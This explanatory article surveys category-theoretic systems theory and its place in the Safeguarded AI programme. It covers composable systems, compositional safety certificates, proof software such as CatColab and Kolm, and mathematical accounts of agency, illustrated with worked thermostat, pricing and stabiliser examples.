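The next state is 19 degrees with the heater on, and the cycle repeats. The temperature swings between 17 and 22 degrees, although the thermostat's thresholds are 19 and 20. At tick 2 the thermostat registers 21 degrees and switches off, but during the same step the heater, still on, warms the room to 22. Neither machine has a ten-step cycle of its own, so the cycle is a small example of behaviour that appears only in the combined system. Every other starting state leads into the same cycle. For instance, a room at 30 degrees cools until it reaches 22 with the heater off.

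Libkind and Myers give the example of two machines that each flip between 0 and 1 whenever they receive a 1. When the first is wired into the second, the pair counts from 0 to 3 in binary.

### A clock that picks out the cycle

A ten-state clock is a Moore machine with states 0 to 9. Each tick moves it to the next state, with 9 followed by 0, and its readout shows the state. A map from this clock to the heated room is a function φ that assigns a state of the room and thermostat to each state of the clock. The definition of a map requires two things:

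- φ(n + 1) is the state that follows φ(n), where 9 + 1 counts as 0
- the temperature displayed in state φ(n) is the one that the interface map assigns to n

The table above defines such a function. For example, φ(2) is (21, on), and the composite moves from there to (22, off), which is φ(3). Ten checks of this kind prove that the cycle continues forever, which no finite simulation could show by itself.

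Maps from other clocks describe other behaviours. A map from a one-state clock would pick out a state that never changes, but this system has no such map because its temperature changes at every tick. Libkind and Myers use a clock whose states are the integers. A map from this clock is a history of the system with no start or end.

The interface map doesn't always determine the behaviour. Libkind and Myers show this with a machine that counts from 0 to 3 but displays only whether its state is odd or even, so two different histories produce the same display. In the heated room, the sequence of temperatures does determine the behaviour, because 22 degrees occurs only once in the cycle and so fixes the position of everything else.

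Maps out of a system simplify it, and the definition of a map rules out bad simplifications. Keeping only whether the heater is on doesn't give a map to a two-state machine driven only by ticks, because "on" is sometimes followed by "on" (at 20 degrees) and sometimes by "off" (at 21). Keeping only whether the temperature is odd or even does give one, since parity flips at every tick. This map proves that every cycle has an even number of states, so no seven-state clock can map to the heated room.

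### Systems that share

Wires in the thermostat example carry signals in one direction. Other systems interact by sharing something, as Libkind observed at the 2021 summit. Open Petri nets are the main example of this in DOTS.

One net describes infection. It has places for susceptible people S and infected people I, and one transition that turns a susceptible and an infected person into two infected people. Another net describes recovery. It has places for infected people I and recovered people R, and one transition that turns an infected person into a recovered person. Each net has two ports, one for each place. The interaction consists of three junctions. The port for S attaches to the first, both ports for I attach to the second, and the port for R attaches to the third. Places attached to the same junction become one place. The result is the standard SIR model of an epidemic.

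| | Moore machines | Open Petri nets |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Inputs and outputs | A set of ports without direction |
| Interaction | A lens | Junctions to which ports attach |
| System | States, readout and update rule | A net whose ports point to places |
| Map | A function on states that respects updates and outputs | Functions on places and transitions that respect what each transition uses and produces |

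Maps between Petri nets also express simplification. Merging R into S maps the SIR model to one in which people who recover can catch the disease again. Another map includes the SIR model as part of a larger one in which some infected people die.

The two kinds of wiring differ substantially. An engineer can copy the temperature to ten thermostats without changing the room, but infection and recovery act on the same infected people. In Corfield's *DOTS, TQFTs and n-theories* (2025), an online discussion of the paper, Baez insisted on distinguishing them. He also said that his epidemiology software would need both, because modellers want to share a population between two models and feed an infection rate computed by one into the other. Libkind had earlier published a way to combine them, which Baez found "a bit ad hoc" but a step in the right direction.

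### What follows about wholes from parts

The definition of a systems theory requires wiring and comparison to be compatible. Libkind and Myers prove that large families of examples satisfy this definition. A modeller supplies simpler data, and their constructions produce interfaces, interactions, systems and maps that satisfy all the required laws. They call such a construction a doctrine.

For systems like Moore machines, the data consists of a notion of space and, for each space of states, a description of the possible changes from each state. Libkind and Myers call this data a tangency. In the room example, a change is a jump to another temperature. For a differential equation, it is a direction and speed. Other doctrines cover systems that share variables and systems that join at ports, such as Petri nets.

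Compatibility is useful when an engineer replaces a part. Suppose a new thermostat also counts how often it has switched. Forgetting the count is a map from the new thermostat to the old one, since the count never affects the setting. The rule for joining squares then gives a map from the heated room with the new thermostat to the room with the old one, so the temperature will still settle between 17 and 22, and the engineer doesn't have to analyse the room again. A proof about a simple model could apply to a complicated one in the same way, provided that somebody finds the map.

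Behaviours of parts combine in a similar way. A ten-state clock can pick out the sequence of temperatures that the room produces under a given sequence of heater settings, or the thermostat's response to a given sequence of temperatures. If each sequence of outputs matches the other machine's inputs, the two behaviours form a behaviour of the composite. Libkind and Myers leave the general theorem on combining behaviours to a later paper, although Myers demonstrated it for some systems in an earlier manuscript.

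They also prove that translations between sets of data become translations between whole theories. Myers's manuscript gives the example of Euler's method, which replaces a differential equation with small steps. Suppose that two rooms, at 20 and 10 degrees, exchange heat through a wall, and each room's temperature changes at an hourly rate equal to the other's temperature minus its own. With a step of 0.1 hours, Euler's method gives 19 and 11 degrees. An engineer can connect the rooms and then apply the method, or apply it to each room and then connect the results. The theorem guarantees that both procedures give the same numbers, but it doesn't guarantee that the numbers are accurate. The exact temperatures are about 19.1 and 10.9 degrees.

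Another translation replaces each probability distribution with the set of outcomes it allows. An engineer can connect probabilistic models and then apply this translation to find which outcomes are possible, and would get the same answer by translating each model before connecting them.

For some properties, combining facts about the parts gives a true but incomplete account of the whole. In the example of three people and a disease, the parts' combined lists of who can infect whom are correct but omit the route from the first person to the third. Category theorists express this with a lax functor, which replaces an equality with a one-way comparison. Corfield suggests that the gap between the combined account and the full one could measure how far a property fails to be compositional. That would be valuable for safety, although measuring the gap still requires computing what happens in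 the whole.

### What the modeller still has to supply

DOTS contains no facts about rooms or thermostats, so its mathematics of composition can't show which model of them is right. The modeller has to decide what the states are, which wires exist and how quickly each part reacts, and small choices matter. For example, if the real thermostat responds within the same step, before the room changes temperature, the cycle has six states, not ten, and the temperature stays between 18 and 21.

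The modeller also has to choose what the wiring may do to signals. A general lens can alter them as well as pass them on. It could, for example, add two degrees to the thermostat's reading, which would hide an important part of the system in what looks like a connection. Libkind and Myers show how to restrict a theory to interactions that only route, copy or discard signals. These are the wiring diagrams that earlier authors had used. This restriction seems sensible for an audit, since it puts everything that transforms a signal inside a box that somebody can inspect.

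The framework also defines what counts as a map without providing a way to find one. Anyone can find the ten-state cycle in the heated room by hand, but a power grid has far too many states for that. Lyapunov functions are an important class of maps that compare a system with a simpler stable one. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) deals with how to combine them.

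The theory's basic vocabulary is provisional. In Corfield's discussion, the category theorist Mike Shulman wasn't sure what made the paper's doctrines "doctrinal" in the usual sense. Myers replied that the definition was only a stepping stone and hadn't quite "carved nature at its joints".

### Checking the conjectures of 2023

The "dynamical systems doctrine" in the three conjectures of Dalrymple and Lynch is roughly what Libkind and Myers now call a tangency, so one can compare the conjectures with the theorems. The 2025 paper proves none of the three conjectures.

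The theory sought in the first conjecture would cover open systems that drift, fluctuate randomly and jump, all in continuous time. Libkind and Myers have one theory for continuous time and another for chance. In the continuous theory, systems are ordinary differential equations, and their solutions are maps from a clock, the equation dt/dt = 1. In the theory with chance, time moves in steps. If the heater worked properly only 90% of the time, the room would be a system in this theory, with a probability for each possible next temperature. Neither theory includes a temperature that changes both continuously and at random.

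An engineer could probably work around this by using Euler's method to turn the continuous model into steps, treating each deterministic outcome as having a probability of 1, and wiring the result to a random model. But this gives up continuous time, one of Dalrymple and Lynch's eight requirements.

According to LocalCharts' *Systems Theory and Systems Practice Discussions* (2024), one group at a three-day meeting in Oxford in March 2024 set out to build the missing theory of random differential equations. Lynch, who helped to organise the meeting, wrote that the group got sidetracked after "an hour of half-remembering functional analysis". The group did find a definition of random behaviour for systems that change in steps. The meeting's list of open problems also included systems that mix continuous change with sudden switches.

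The same list included combining known probabilities with unknown ones. DOTS has made this easier to state. Its construction works with any representation of uncertainty in which independent outcomes can be combined in either order. The obvious mixture of chance and free choice doesn't meet this condition, but the better mixture that Dalrymple reported in 2024 should, although Libkind and Myers don't include it among their examples.

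To satisfy the second conjecture, a theory must include Judea Pearl's causal diagrams. The heated room's records are misleading in the same way as the backup power station's, because over the cycle the temperature averages 19 degrees when the heater is on and 20 when it is off. In DOTS, an engineer can naturally model an intervention by cutting the wire from the thermostat and fixing the heater's input at "on", after which the room warms without limit. But Libkind and Myers don't prove that the framework reproduces Pearl's rules for working out the effects of interventions from data.

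The third conjecture, Dalrymple and Lynch's "big tent", was that a single theory could do both jobs. Baez has applied the phrase to DOTS, but so far DOTS contains many separate theories rather than the single one they described. A modeller can translate between some of them, which is useful and may be enough for many purposes.

Libkind and Myers didn't set out to prove these conjectures, and they covered a limited range of examples partly for lack of time. Myers said in the discussion that they "just had time for these three" doctrines, and sketched another for Petri nets whose tokens carry data. At the Oxford meeting, Lynch had asked everyone to ground new theory in concrete examples, which he later admitted was "very easy to forget when you are a category theorist".

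### The document due in September 2026

In July 2026, The Cognitive Revolution described the subject of the long theory document as mathematical world modelling at multiple scales. It is unclear whether the document has appeared. On 6 October, the Topos Institute's front page listed new posts on computation and on modelling with language models, but did not mention the document. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence, because the group could have delivered the document to ARIA privately or published it elsewhere.

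There are better clues to what it was meant to contain. In *Towards a Foundation for General Systems Theory*, Myers names three tasks for the subject: designing complex systems, analysing their behaviour, and specifying desirable behaviour and checking whether a system achieves it. The 2025 paper mostly covers the first and begins the second. Libkind and Myers promised further papers on behaviours and on "certified systems theories", in which each system comes with evidence that it has some property, and wiring systems together also combines their evidence.

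Part of this was still in progress in late August 2026, when Nachmany (2026) presented a way to add logic to the framework in the talk *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*. It lets a modeller write a question such as "is there a state that never changes?" as a formal statement attached to a system. Nachmany still cited the 2025 paper as the source for DOTS. The next steps listed in the talk included stronger logics and certificates for specific Moore machines, with a demonstration that each certificate holds exactly when the machine has the property it certifies.

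## Proofs about composite systems and the software to hold them

To guarantee safety, an engineer with a theory of how systems fit together still needs a certificate for each part and a rule that turns those certificates into one for the whole. In April 2026 Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers published such a rule for systems described with DOTS. It combines two older ideas, Lyapunov functions from engineering and assume-guarantee reasoning from computer science.

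### A quantity that keeps falling

A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number that is zero where the system should settle, is positive everywhere else, and falls as the system runs. A ball in a bowl loses energy to friction, for example, so an engineer can conclude, without calculating its path, that it will come to rest. *Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (2026), a separate categorical treatment, notes that the numbers matter less than the regions they mark out. If the number can't rise, the system can't leave the region of states whose number is at or below its current one.

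Suppose that two online shops sell the same product and each uses a program to set its price. Let x and y be the amounts, in pounds, by which the two prices exceed their normal level. Each program pulls its own price back towards normal but also follows its rival:

x′ = −2x + cy
y′ = cx − 2y

Here x′ and y′ are hourly rates of change, and c is how strongly each program follows the other. If the rival's price stays at normal, then x′ = −2x and the shop's own price returns to normal, whatever c is. So each program would pass a test on its own.

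For the pair, one can try V = x² + y² as a Lyapunov function. Its rate of change is

V′ = 2xx′ + 2yy′ = −4x² − 4y² + 4cxy

Since 2xy is never more than x² + y², V′ is at most −(4 − 2c)V. With c = 1, V falls at a rate of at least 2V. If both prices start £1 too high, they are less than a penny too high five hours later. With c = 3, the connection makes the pair unstable, although each program is stable alone. The same starting prices are then about £148 too high after five hours.

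The proof for c = 1 took a little algebra and didn't require solving the equations. For this reason, Ammann calls Lyapunov functions the canonical example of a certificate. An AI can do the hard work of finding the function, and a small trusted program can check it. When nobody can write the function by hand, researchers can train a neural network to serve as one.

### Promises that depend on other promises

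The calculation for V used both programs' equations at once, which becomes impractical with thousands of parts from different makers. In assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated in 1985, each part comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption is true. The battery contract described earlier is an example.

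Such promises can depend on each other without making the argument circular. Suppose each shop guarantees that its price will be within £10 of normal tomorrow if both prices are within £10 of normal today. If somebody checks that both prices are in range on the first day, it follows that they are in range on the second, therefore on the third, and so on.

For machines that change in steps, *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* expresses a part's certificate as two conditions:

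- if the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe
- if the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee

The wiring needs a certificate too. The parts' guarantees, together with the whole system's assumptions about its surroundings, must imply every part's assumption. The parts' guarantees must also imply the whole system's guarantee. If the parts and the wiring are all certified, so is the composite. A separate rule lets a detailed system inherit the certificate of a simpler system it maps to.

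Capucci and Myers noticed that the two conditions on a part have almost the same form as the update rule and readout of a Moore machine. A certified machine is therefore itself a Moore machine, built from sets with a record of which elements are acceptable. Their main theorem generalizes this. If a modeller specifies what counts as a property of a state and of a change of state, and shows that the two are compatible, the theorem gives a theory of certified systems in which the rules for wiring and comparison both hold.

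The wiring rule never certifies an unsafe system, but it can fail to certify a safe one. The heated room in the previous section settles between 17 and 22 degrees, yet no upper limit can be proved by combining a property of the room with a separate property of the thermostat. The room is sometimes at 22 and the heater is sometimes on, so separate properties have to allow both at once. A room at 22 with the heater on would warm to 23, then 24, and so on. The system is safe because the heater is never on when the room is at 22, but to use that fact an engineer would have to certify the room and thermostat as a single machine.

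### Sharing out the decay

For differential equations, Capucci and Myers use input-to-state stability, a concept that the control theorist Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. A system with this property returns towards its resting point, except for a disturbance whose size depends on the size of its inputs. A certificate for one shop treats the rival's price as an unknown input:

(x²)′ ≤ −2x² + (c²/2)y²

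This holds because the difference between the two sides is 2(x − cy/2)², which is never negative. The other shop has the same certificate with x and y exchanged, and adding the two gives

V′ ≤ −(2 − c²/2)V

Each shop's certificate guarantees a decay rate of 2, and the connection reduces this by c²/2. With c = 1 the reduction is 0.5, so V falls at a rate of at least 1.5V. With c = 3 the reduction would be 4.5, which is more than the 2 available. The method works for any c below 2, and at c = 2 the pair does stop settling. The guaranteed rate of 1.5V is lower than the 2V from the direct calculation because neither certificate includes information about how the other shop works.

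Capucci and Myers call this allowance for a connection "slack". Slack adds up as an engineer connects more parts, and some decay must remain after the total is subtracted. Their main theorem doesn't cover this case because its construction has no place to record slack, so they built the theory of certified differential equations separately.

A control engineer would find most of this familiar. Sontag had already shown that systems with input-to-state stability keep it when one feeds into the next, and Capucci and Myers use his result as their worked example. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) describes earlier methods that certify each part and then check a "small-gain-like condition", roughly that a disturbance shrinks as it travels around a loop. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta handled circular contracts in networks of weakly coupled linear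 systems in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020). Saoud, Girard and Fribourg did similar work for continuous-time systems in *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (2021).

The categorical version mostly adds organisation. It keeps the certificate for the wiring separate from those for the parts, so a shop can replace its pricing program with any other that has the same certificate without redoing the proof for the pair. The same rules apply to digital controllers, random processes and differential equations, which would let one piece of software handle all of them. This is useful for a toolkit but adds no new knowledge about the two shops. Capucci acknowledged this in a comment on Baez's *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, calling the programme "next-gen control theory" and saying that much of the category theorists' part was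 "putting together already existing things", with the novelty mostly in doing it all at once.

Someone still has to find the certificates, and Ghasemi and colleagues point out that designing contracts, especially circular ones, is much harder than using them. Suppose that one shop follows its rival with strength 8 and the other with strength ¼. The pair still settles, but x² + y² can rise along the way, so it no longer proves that they settle. The function x² + 32y² works, but neither shop could discover the 32 by studying only its own program. Makers of different parts may therefore need to negotiate before their certificates can be combined.

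Capucci and Myers left practical implementations to future work. They also hope to cover properties that unfold over time, using the supermartingales that Mirco Giacobbe's project studies.

### CatColab

The most developed software from this group is CatColab, the Topos Institute's browser-based tool for building models together. Patterson announced it in *CatColab* (2024) as a way to make modelling in languages based on category theory more accessible. Topos demonstrated it to about 50 category theorists and software engineers at a programme meeting in Bristol in August 2025.

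| Date | Version | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | First public demo | Basic model editor |
| January 2026 | 0.4 | Models built from other models, new analyses of Petri nets |
| March 2026 | 0.5 | Joining Petri nets at shared places |
| June 2026 | 0.6 | Joining models of every supported kind, simple differential equations |

Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) and *CatColab v0.6* (2026) describe the recent features. With version 0.6, a user could enter the two pricing programs as separate models, join them, read off the combined equations and simulate what happens when c = 3. The release notes don't mention a way to prove that V falls when c = 1, so for now CatColab covers the modelling half of the plan but not the guarantees.

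The demonstrations are also small. One joins two copies of a predator–prey diagram so that foxes eat rabbits and rabbits eat grass. Another defines sine and cosine by differential equations and feeds them into a system that Topos calls "entirely fictional". Topos plans to use a new connection to the programming language Julia for more advanced simulations, but the connection so far runs only one proof of concept. The release notes do not include the number of users.

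The link to industry is still limited. CatColab can import Petri nets from Petrinaut, an editor made by the start-up HASH, but Topos labels this feature experimental. HASH leads one of the programme's supply-chain projects. It has said it is working with chemical and biopharmaceutical firms, and in May 2026 it was still looking for partners in other industries.

In his mid-2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said there wasn't anything for world modelling "that you could like go and play with". CatColab was already public, so he probably meant tools that can prove things about large models. No major release seems to have changed this since. *tim hosgood*, the Topos Institute's list of posts by one of its researchers, runs to 5 October 2026 but includes nothing about CatColab after the announcements of versions 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. This isn't conclusive, because Topos released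 version 0.3 without a post.

### The categorical core and Kolm

It is harder to tell what became of the "categorical core", the programming software that Baez described in November 2025. The name doesn't appear in Ammann's thesis of May 2026. The software may now be part of Kolm, the programme's proof database, or it may still be a separate project.

Dalrymple described Kolm as more a database than a proof assistant, though it is both. It would check proofs piece by piece as many contributors build them. He expects future AI research to come from "a million geniuses in a data center", so he wants a very large number of AI agents to be able to work on one proof with little overhead. By mid-2026, some early code was on GitHub.

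The plan is for Kolm to work with Lean, the language in which mathematicians and AI systems now write many computer-checked proofs. Lean users would be able to use Kolm for a step in a proof, and Kolm would import theorems already checked in Lean. Dalrymple mentioned SafeVerify as a safeguard for these imports. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool checks that a Lean proof matches its specification and guards against tricks such as adding extra axioms.

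Kolm would then accept Lean's result without repeating the work. In *Formal Reasoning using Distributed Assertions*, Al Wardani, Chaudhuri and Miller have already designed a way for one proof assistant to use another's theorems if it trusts their source. This saves a lot of computing, but a mistake in one system can spread to every system that trusts it.

### What a new proof system would add to Lean

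On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct on 21 November (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, ran computer checks that confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). If existing tools can handle a proof of that size, the programme needs a good reason to build new ones.

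Ammann had already given her reasons in her thesis of May 2026. She argued that today's proof software was designed for people, who write text files and work at human speed. In the system she wants, agents would store models and proofs as structured objects that they could search directly. Each agent would work on its own copy and merge it later. If two changes conflicted, the database would report which constraint they violated, whereas ordinary version control reports which lines differ. The database would accept no theorem without a proof, and adding a fact wouldn't require rechecking everything. It would also keep certificates next to the models they certify, along with counterexamples to the ones that failed.

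The Riemann proof weakens the argument from size but not the argument from change. Unlike a theorem about prime numbers, which stays proved, a model of a power grid changes whenever an operator installs a transformer, and someone then has to know which of several thousand certificates still apply. A database designed for that job could be very useful. Certificates that compose would make the job easier, because replacing one part would leave the other parts' certificates valid.

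Even so, the advantage over Lean may be modest. Lean can already recheck only the files that a change affects, and its users are building some of what it lacks. *Updates* (GasStationManager, 2026) describes a registry of Lean projects kept in separate places, with automatic checks on the proofs and a way for human experts to approve the specifications. AI models have also been trained on a great deal of Lean and almost no Kolm. The certificates don't require a new system either, since the proof about V would take only a few lines in Lean.

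Making Kolm compatible with Lean is therefore a sensible precaution. A fair test would have the same AI agents maintain the same changing model in both systems and compare the resources each requires. Until someone does that, the case for Kolm rests on its design.

There may be few early users to learn from. ARIA has now put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. But Dalrymple didn't expect useful world-modelling tools until the end of 2027, when the programme finishes, so these teams will probably have to rely mostly on existing software.

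### A correct proof about the wrong shops

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated briefly, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than a century, so a computer-checked proof would leave little to doubt. A certificate for a power grid depends on a statement that might run to thousands of pages, and any of those pages could describe the grid incorrectly.

The same problem occurs in two lines of equations. Suppose c = 1, but each program uses an hour-old record of its own price. If both prices have been £1 too high for the past hour, they fall to normal in about 42 minutes, overshoot, and then swing back and forth by growing amounts. The proof that V falls is still correct for programs that use current prices, but it doesn't apply to these two.

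People who write machine-checked proofs sometimes warn about the limits of their own work. *Formally Verified Security for PQ-DAS / leanDA* presents a Lean proof, produced with a lot of help from AI, about a method for checking that data is available to a network. Its author cautions that the proof concerns an abstract scheme, relies on assumptions about abstract components, and can't replace an audit of the software that people eventually run.

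Dalrymple answers that the proofs would rest on science. An AI might prove that, if the science is true, the chance of a particular disaster is below some limit, and people who trust the science could then trust the limit. He thinks that physics at the scale of human infrastructure is essentially settled, and that thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI, could check a formal model of it. The model would only have to support proofs of claims such as "the probability of three hurricanes at once is less than 1%", not forecast the weather 15 years ahead. A neural network could help solve the equations, since a program can check how closely a proposed solution satisfies them.

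This answer is fairly good for the laws of physics but weaker for the other facts in a model, such as which cable runs where, what settings an engineer chose last week, or how old a program's data is. No scientific theory supplies these facts, and they cause a lot of ordinary failures. Part of Ammann's programme develops ways for people to find hidden assumptions of this kind.

She also wants software to compare incoming observations with the model while a system runs. In the two shops' model, V never rises, so a monitor would detect the error soon after the prices passed through normal, at about 42 minutes, and could freeze both prices while they were still within a few pence of where they should be.

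## Categorical accounts of what an agent is

The certificates in the previous section only require the two pricing programs to be systems with inputs, outputs and states, whether or not they are agents. But the organisers of the 2021 summit had wanted a definition of agency that would specify where an agent ends, what it can do and perhaps what it believes. Such a definition would help alignment most if researchers could apply it to a trained AI system and learn something they didn't already know.

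### An agent as a table of options

Scott Garrabrant of MIRI proposed one account in 2020, in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first of a series of online posts. He started with an agent's choices, whereas most theories start with fixed inputs and outputs, which an agent that is part of its own world doesn't have. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns a possible world a·e to each pair of options a and e.

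His simplest example is a person who may or may not carry an umbrella:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

Garrabrant represents an agent and its environment as a table, with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns. He derives versions of outputs and inputs from this table. An agent controls a fact if one row makes it true in every column and another row makes it false in every column. For example, a person choosing whether to carry an umbrella controls whether they have one, but not whether it rains.

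An agent observes a fact if it can make its choices depend on that fact. This means that for any two rows of the table, there has to be a row that matches the first wherever the fact is true and the second wherever it is false. This person can't observe the rain, because the table has no row for "carry an umbrella only if it rains". Adding that row and its opposite, "carry an umbrella only if it's sunny", gives the table for someone who looks out of the window before deciding.

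Garrabrant proved that no agent can both control and observe the same fact, as long as the environment has at least one option. For example, if a person who controls whether they carry an umbrella could also observe whether they were carrying one, their options would have to include "carry one if I'm not carrying one, and leave it at home if I am", which is contradictory.

The definitions let a remote possibility make too much difference to what someone controls. If a third column stands for a meteor that hits the earth before the person is born, every row leads to the same world in that column, so the person can't guarantee having an umbrella and therefore controls nothing. Garrabrant's remedy is an operation that lets a modeller assume there is no meteor and then ask what the person controls.

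### Moving the line between agent and world

The same four worlds can form other tables. If the person and the weather together count as the agent, the table has four rows and one column, and the agent controls everything and observes nothing. If the agent is a bystander, the table has one row and four columns, and the agent observes everything and controls nothing. Swapping the rows and columns of the original table makes the weather the agent. What an agent controls and observes therefore depends on which parts of the world count as the agent, and the frames describe this dependence exactly.

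The level of description also matters. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a version written for philosophers, shows how to turn a frame over detailed worlds into a frame over coarser ones. If the coarse description records only the weather, the two rows of the umbrella table become identical. Identical rows count as a single act, so the person is a bystander at this level.

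A morphism compares two frames. It consists of a function g, which sends each option of the first agent to an option of the second, and a function h, which sends each option of the second environment back to an option of the first. They have to satisfy

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

where f is an option of the second environment and ⋆ is the second frame's rule. In other words, it makes no difference which of the two tables one uses to look up the result. For example, a driver who can take the coast road or the motorway might discover a third road through the countryside. A morphism leads from the driver's old table to the new one. Garrabrant and colleagues use comparisons between frames to define when one agent is part of another, as a sales department is part of a company. By the same definition, a person who has made a commitment is part of the person who hadn't yet made it and had more options.

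Garrabrant acknowledged that Cartesian frames, with their tables and morphisms, are exactly what mathematicians already called Chu spaces. Category theory therefore supplied existing operations, including one that combines two agents into a third that can do whatever the two could do as a team. The theorem about control and observation came from asking what the tables mean for agency, and its proof takes a few lines and doesn't need category theory.

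The frames have had some influence on alignment research. The Alignment Newsletter devoted an issue to them, and *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) used them to model agents because they separate an agent from its environment while still treating the agent as part of the world. Garrabrant soon moved on to finite factored sets, the theory he presented at the summit. The AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) introduced this theory as an attempt to model dependencies without taking belief or agency as basic.

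Cartesian frames take agency as basic, since they assume that the agent can freely choose a row of the table. The definition allows a river to be treated as an agent whose options are its possible courses. The frames also leave out what the agent wants, what it will do and how likely each column is. To find an agent in a trained network, a researcher would have to know the agent's options before drawing the table, and working out those options is most of the problem.

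### Updating beliefs in reverse

Toby St Clere Smithe's *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022) builds on the idea that a brain assigns probabilities to the possible causes of its sensations and updates them, at least approximately, by Bayes's rule. Smithe wanted to build such a reasoner by connecting small parts.

Updates compose in reverse order. Suppose it rains on 60% of nights. The street is wet in the morning after 60% of rainy nights and 10% of dry ones. A person in bed hears car tyres hiss on 90% of mornings when the street is wet and 20% when it is dry. Process f leads from the night's weather to the state of the street, and process g leads from the state of the street to the sound.

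The person hears a hiss and wants to know whether it rained. They can work this out in two steps:

- From the sound to the street: the street is wet on 40% of mornings overall, and the hiss raises this to 75%.
- From the street to the night: it has rained before 90% of wet mornings and 40% of dry ones, so the chance that it rained is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 40% = 77.5%.

Applying Bayes's rule to the whole chain at once gives the same answer. If p is the prior belief about the night, f(p) is the resulting forecast for the street, and a dagger marks an update, the rule is

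(g∘f)†ₚ = f†ₚ ∘ g†_f(p)

The processes run from night to street to sound, and the updates run in reverse. Each update also requires a forecast from the forward direction, such as the 40% figure used in the step from sound to street. This two-way pattern resembles the lenses that connect Moore machines. Smithe calls the probabilistic version a Bayesian lens.

Brains can't usually compute exact updates, so the theory also has to cover approximate ones. If the person overestimates the chance of a wet street by 10 points, at 85%, the estimate for rain becomes 82.5%, which is 5 points too high. When error is measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, the total error for the street and the night together is always the error in the first backward step plus the average error in the second. Smithe's statistical games attach scores of this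 kind to the parts of a reasoner, so that a modeller can study how the score of the whole depends on them.

In a talk at the 2021 summit, Smithe asked how systems find their own "right abstractions", according to the Topos Institute. The talk offered first steps towards a compositional theory of active inference, which extends the Bayesian brain hypothesis from perception to action. In active inference, an agent can reduce the mismatch between its predictions and its sensations by changing either its beliefs or the world.

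The reversal rule follows directly from Bayes's rule, and engineers who estimate hidden states from noisy data already reason backwards along such chains. Smithe's version organises these calculations and gives a precise account of how approximations combine. It describes how to build a reasoner out of parts, but doesn't show that a network trained in some other way reasons like this.

Smithe worked at the Topos Institute and later at VERSES, a company that develops AI based on active inference. It is unclear whether AI safety funding paid for the research, because none of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant recommendations for Topos mentions it.

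### When a controller models its environment

In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. If this were true in a strong sense, any AI that reliably kept part of the world in a chosen state would have to contain a model of that part, and alignment researchers could look for that model. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II* connects a later version of the idea to the agent-structure problem, which is roughly whether something that behaves like an agent must be built like one.

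That later version, the internal model principle, comes from control theory. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl, Capucci and Virgo, 2025) examines whether the "models" in control theory are related to the beliefs of a Bayesian reasoner. Matteo Capucci also works on certificates for composite systems.

Their setting has an environment that causes disturbances, a plant that the disturbances affect, and a controller that reacts to the plant. Suppose that a machine with a four-step cycle shakes a camera. It pushes the camera up by one degree on steps 1 and 3, and down by one degree on steps 2 and 4. A stabiliser also pushes up or down by one degree. The camera's next tilt is the sum of the two pushes, so it is level if they cancel. The stabiliser receives only the camera's current tilt and follows three rules:

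- if the camera is level, reverse the direction of the push
- if the camera is tilted up, push down next
- if the camera is tilted down, push up next

If both start by pushing up, the system develops as follows:

| Tick | Machine's step | Machine's push | Stabiliser's push | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | up | up | level |
| 1 | 2 | down | down | 2° up |
| 2 | 3 | up | down | 2° down |
| 3 | 4 | down | up | level |
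| 4 | 1 | up | down | level |

From tick 3 onwards the pushes always cancel. Other starting states lead to the same pattern within four ticks.

Baltieri and colleagues count one system as a model of another if a map from the second onto the first respects how both change. The map that kept only whether the heated room's temperature was odd or even did this. Once the camera is steady, the stabiliser pushes down on steps 1 and 3 and up on steps 2 and 4. Sending each step to its push gives such a map, so the stabiliser models the machine. The model is crude because it doesn't distinguish step 1 from step 3.

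Apart from the division into environment, plant and controller, the classical theorem needs three assumptions:

- From every starting state, the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there.
- The controller's next state then depends only on its current state, and no longer on the plant.
- Each remaining state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

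The stabiliser satisfies all three assumptions. Baltieri and colleagues show that the first two already imply that the controller models the whole system, including the controller itself. The third is needed only to conclude that the controller models the environment, and they find that assumption hard to justify in practice.

The main theorem uses the map in reverse, so that each state of the controller corresponds to the set of environment states it could occur with. "Push down" corresponds to steps 1 and 3, and "push up" to steps 2 and 4. An observer can treat these sets as beliefs. When the stabiliser reverses its push, the belief changes from {1, 3} to {2, 4}, as it should. For systems without inputs, the theorem guarantees that every model in the control theorist's sense gives beliefs that change consistently in this way.

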